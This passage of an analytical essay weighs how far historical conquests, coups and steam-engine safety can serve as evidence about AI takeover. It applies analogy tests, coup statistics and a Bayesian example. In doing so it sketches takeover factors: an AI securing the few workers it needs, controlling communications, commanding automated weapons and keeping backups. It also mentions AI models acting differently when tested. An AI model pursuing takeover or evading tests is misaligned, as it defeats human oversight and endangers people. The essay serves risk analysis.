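Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. *The AI apocalypse myth* calls the relationship between AIs and humans symbiotic, and a reply to it points out that humans depend on animals too and keep most of them as livestock. Being needed doesn't always keep people alive, either. Stalin needed the peasants as much as Lenin had, but his government took so much grain in 1932 and 1933 that millions starved. On Hispaniola, the first Spanish colony in the Americas, settlers depended on the Taíno to mine gold and grow food, and worked many of them to death. The settlers needed workers but not the Taíno in particular, so they replaced those who died from overwork, hunger and disease with captives from other islands and then from Africa.

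An AI's material needs give it a strong reason today not to kill the people who maintain it, and those people could resist it by refusing to work. But rulers' similar dependence on their subjects helps explain why whole populations have usually survived usurpers and conquerors. Anyone reassured by that record is relying on a need that companies are now spending heavily to reduce.

How many people an AI needs also affects how well they could resist it. Kapp could not arrest 12 million strikers. If keeping the AIs running took only a few thousand people, an AI or its human allies might bribe or guard them all. Cotra warns that a small number of coerced workers or willing defectors could then be enough to keep the AIs running. She wants researchers to map the whole AI production process and track how many people it still requires. Her figure of tens of millions of people is a guess, because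 she knows of no such map.

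## How much weight can historical cases carry as evidence?

Cortés needed the people he conquered to keep working, whereas an AI might one day not need people at all. Whether a difference like this ruins the comparison depends on what the comparison is meant to show. Philosophers have studied this general problem, mostly using examples from science.

### How to test an analogy

*Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes the basic form of an argument from analogy. A known case and a new case share some features, the known case has a further feature, and so the new case probably has it too. In 1785, for example, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life because, like Earth, they orbit the sun and rotate, and several have moons.

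Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, set out arguments from analogy in a table with one column for each case. The rows show how the two cases resemble each other, and the columns show how the features within each case are connected, especially which ones cause others. Reid's planets resemble Earth in several ways, but that helps his argument only if those features have something to do with life.

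The number of similarities between two cases is a poor measure of an analogy's strength, because irrelevant similarities add nothing. Being the same colour is logically similar to being the same length, since both relations divide things into matching sets. But the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups is no reason to think that lines of the same length do. A difference between two cases can even strengthen an argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that Mars might have had life too. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than ancient Mars did, but ancient Mars is the better candidate because it was warmer. Similarly, an AI's ability to keep backup copies strengthens the argument from Cortés's conquest to AI takeover, because it makes winning easier for the AI than it was for Cortés.

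Hesse therefore required the shared features to be causes of the outcome in the known case, and no essential cause to be known to be missing from the new one. This seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as well. He was right, although he didn't know what connected the twelve properties to the thirteenth. (He also asked for an experiment, so he did not treat the list as proof.)

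In Paul Bartha's more flexible version, published in 2010, someone drawing an analogy must explain what connects the shared features to the outcome in the known case. They must also show that the connection could hold in the new case, with nothing it depends on known to be missing. A difference between the cases matters only if it breaks this connection. An AI's need for power stations is therefore a serious problem for the claim that it could survive without humans, but it has no bearing on the claim that small forces sometimes beat large ones.

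The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 shows how the test works. A sceptic might argue that the plotters had tanks in Moscow and still failed, so an AI with similar access would fail too.

| Moscow, August 1991 | Part in the failure | Counterpart in an AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The plotters ran the army, the police and the KGB | None, since it helped them | An AI might have the access but not the authority |
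| Yeltsin stayed free and kept communicating | Large, since it showed that people were resisting | Present, unless the AI controls communications |
| The plotters doubted that their troops would obey | Very large, since they called off the attack | Present if the AI needs human soldiers, absent if its weapons obey it directly |
| The plotters were reluctant to cause a massacre | Probably large | Unknown, since it depends on the AI's training |
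| The plotters were men in their fifties and sixties | Little or none | None, but this hardly matters |

The argument works fairly well against an AI that needs human soldiers, but badly against one that controls an automated army, because such an AI would not face desertion.

Filling in the middle column takes historical judgment. If the 1991 plotters failed mainly because they could not bring themselves to shoot, the important question is how an AI's training would affect its willingness to kill. Two people who explain the plotters' failure differently could agree about every fact in the table and still disagree about the argument.

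An analogy that passes the test may still support only a weak conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing that it has a particular probability. Bartha's own defence of analogy covers only the first. Analogies with human takeovers can quite easily show that AI takeover deserves investigation, but people often use them as if they showed how probable it is.

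### Barnett's case against analogies

Matthew Barnett, who argued with Kokotajlo about smallpox, made a broader criticism in 2024. He collected ten comparisons people had used to discuss AI risk, including aliens, octopuses, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. He thought such comparisons give people a detailed picture of how AI will behave without any model to support it.

Barnett also objected that people choose analogies for the feelings they produce. Ajeya Cotra had relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young but tear off your face when it grows up. Barnett asked why the animal should not be a golden retriever. He accepted that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is possible, but not that it shows misalignment is likely.

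He still thinks analogies can explain a new idea or convey what someone has in mind, and that past cases can help establish a base rate. But he thinks anyone doing the latter should look for all the relevant cases, including those that suggest the opposite conclusion. Otherwise, he would prefer people to argue directly about how AI systems work.

None of Barnett's ten examples is a coup or a conquest. Historical cases have an advantage over analogies to aliens because historians can investigate what caused them. But they are still easy to cherry-pick. A writer can choose Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire to make AI sound dangerous, or Nat Turner's failed rebellion to make it sound safe.

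Several readers defended analogies. One said that people should judge a comparison by the point it is used to make, not by how similar the two things are overall. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and the comparison is useful even though a field can't be tied in a knot. Bartha's test supports the same conclusion. Another reader doubted that Barnett had a better method. Barnett expected AIs to join society gradually, in roles that people had designed for them, and called this a fairly simple extension of existing trends. But choosing which trends to extend also takes informal judgment, and he had not set out an explicit model either.

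The most important defence of the historical cases is that they can refute claims of impossibility. Cortés's victory, for example, refutes the claim that small forces never win. Barnett's concession about the chimpanzee already allows for this. But a counterexample has to address the sceptic's actual reason for thinking an AI takeover is impossible. The argument "People were wrong about Cortés, so they may be wrong about AI" doesn't, and could be used equally well to defend perpetual motion.

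Barnett's advice to argue directly about AI systems is easier to follow now than it was in 2024, because researchers have since measured how well AIs persuade people, how cheating spreads between agents, and when agents collude. Unlike historical cases, these experiments study AI. But they have their own problems, and anyone citing them still has to argue that behaviour in a small test will carry over to a larger setting.

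### Steam engines and conquests

Sceptics use analogies too. Caplan compares robots to domesticated animals, and LeCun argues from elephants. In their exchange about waiting on AI risk, Kokotajlo told Hanson that they both reasoned from history but chose different parts of it. Hanson drew on the steam engine and other machinery, while Kokotajlo drew on colonial conquests and revolutions.

Bartha's questions apply to both. Steam boilers killed many people in the nineteenth century, and engineers, inspectors and insurers gradually made them much safer. Hanson expects a similar process for AI. It worked for boilers partly because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present, and because an explosion harmed only the people nearby and left wreckage to study. Some AI models behave differently when they think they are being tested, and after a successful takeover nobody would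 be able to improve the next design. These differences are critical if AIs are misaligned and capable enough, but not if they are ordinary products with ordinary faults.

The conquests share a weakness with Kokotajlo's story about Atlantis. In both, the newcomers arrived with their own aims, whereas developers shape an AI's aims, though imperfectly.

The choice between the two histories therefore depends largely on whether alignment will work. People who expect it to work will find the steam engine a natural comparison, while those who expect it to fail will prefer the conquistadors, so using either comparison to settle whether it will work is circular. The same problem arises when people cite Cortés as a precedent but answer every reassuring precedent by saying that AI is different. AI may well be different, but then they need to explain why the difference doesn't also rule out Cortés.

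### What coup statistics measure

Coups are the only cases in this debate numerous enough to give a useful success rate. Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* later counted 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. These occurred across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about four attempts per hundred country-years.

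Coup attempts became much less common after the 1960s, but their success rate did not fall. From 2003 to 2010, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. That could easily be luck, since if each attempt had a 50% chance of success, at least 12 of 18 would succeed about 12% of the time.

Capozza argues that the success rate of past coups, about one half, reflects the odds plotters will accept and doesn't measure how weak their governments are. Because "coups are launched, not drawn", the attempts on record are those whose plotters thought their chances good enough to justify the risk of execution. On this argument, the rate doesn't show that a government has an even chance of surviving any attempt to overthrow it, including one by an AI.

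The earlier inequality about an AI's incentives shows why, since it applies to human plotters too. If they stand to gain as much by winning as they would lose by failing, they wait for an even chance of success. Suppose such a chance comes every five years in a fragile country and every fifty years in a stable one. Over a century, the fragile country has 20 attempts and the stable one has 2. About half the attempts succeed in each country, although the fragile country's government is in far more danger.

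This would explain why the success rate stayed near one half while attempts became rare. Capozza adds that the rate is highest for the plotters with the least firepower, which would be strange if the rate measured strength. Poorly armed plotters may have to wait for a better opportunity.

In Capozza's model, a faction's weight in a coup comes from its weapons, its place in the chain of command and how close it is to the centre of power. People with none of these add nothing, however many there are. If that is right, Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would matter much less at the decisive moment than a few copies with access to weapons or military orders. The model also implies that undecided members of the elite act early, because the winners purge the losers. Indiscriminate terror makes this worse for a government, presumably because it endangers even loyal people, while selective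 terror protects the government.

However, the figure of one half may be partly a coincidence. In Albrecht and colleagues' data, elite officers succeeded far more often than other officers, so the overall rate depends on how many of each made an attempt. Capozza's argument is consistent with this gap, since a defence minister has more to lose than a captain and should wait for better odds. But a defence minister may also be more powerful, and the success rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

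*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) tries to estimate separately how desirable a coup is, how strong the regime is and how good the participants' information is. It uses a statistical model that treats coups as coordination games in which people have imperfect information. If the method works, researchers can learn about the strength of governments from the historical record, though not from the raw success rate alone. The estimates depend on assumptions about how plotters behave.

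Both approaches imply that the success rate of human coups can't be carried over to AI. An AI with little to lose would accept much worse odds than one that dreaded failure, so their success rates could be completely different even against the same government defences. A success rate also doesn't show how many attempts to expect. An AI takeover would also have to reach far beyond one country and last much longer than a week.

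The datasets also leave out most of the plots that never became attempts. In a review of Singh's book for War on the Rocks, Orbach reports Singh's complaint that scholars seldom study even the coups that failed, and several of the older lists that Powell and Thyne consulted recorded only successes. Powell and Thyne included failures but rejected 167 reported events in which nobody had openly tried to take power. Most were plots or rumours, such as an alleged conspiracy in Haiti in 2000 that ended with the arrest of eight senior police officers. Counting all 167 as failures would lower the success rate from 50% to about 36%. That count would include some plots that governments invented, but it would also miss an unknown number of real plotters who gave up without anyone finding out. For AI, the abandoned plots might be the most useful cases, since they would show which safeguards stopped people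 from trying.

### How far history should move the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. The odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of how probable the evidence is under each. If the evidence is equally probable under both, the odds stay the same.

Suppose that someone is considering three views about a misaligned AI that tries to take over. One is that it can't succeed, because small groups never defeat large societies. The others are that it could succeed but probably would not ("hard"), and that it probably would ("easy"). The evidence is the historical record, in which a few small groups conquered large societies, many others failed, and about half of coup attempts succeeded. All the numbers here are invented for illustration:

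| View | Probability before | Chance of seeing this record if the view is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible, because small groups never win | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard | 40% | 25% | 80% |
| Easy | 10% | 25% | 20% |

The record rules out the view that small groups never win, and that view's 50% is divided between the other two. The probability that takeover is easy doubles, from 10% to 20%, but "hard" remains four times as likely as "easy".

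Both views get 25% because the difficulty of an AI takeover depends mostly on what AIs and their defenders can do, which had no effect on Mexico in 1521. Someone might argue that human societies would look a little more fragile in a world where takeover is easy. Changing the last figure in that column from 25% to 30% would raise the probability of "easy" from 20% to 23%.

A direct test could make much more difference. For example, AI agents might seize control of a realistic copy of a government's computer network in an exercise where skilled people defend it. If that result had a 60% chance when takeover is easy and a 10% chance when it is hard, it would raise the probability of "easy" from the 20% in the table to 60%.

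The sceptic could also avoid refutation by saying that small groups *rarely* win. Suppose this view gives the historical record a 10% chance instead of zero. The view's probability then falls from 50% to 29%, while "hard" rises to 57% and "easy" to only 14%. Much of the force of the conquistador argument therefore depends on the sceptic believing that small groups never win.

Many readers also already know about the conquest of Mexico. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that evidence a person already knows should, strictly speaking, already be part of their starting probabilities. Someone who learned about Cortés at school can't count the conquest as new evidence each time an essay mentions it. An analogy can still help by making people notice that they had never compared what they knew about Cortés with what they believed about AI. Some philosophers think it is reasonable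 to revise one's starting probabilities in such cases, but there is no agreed rule for how much to revise them.

Historical cases can carry more weight on narrower questions about people. For example, whether officers would believe a confident announcement that a coup had succeeded depends on how they think. Past coups provide direct evidence about that, even if an AI writes the announcement.
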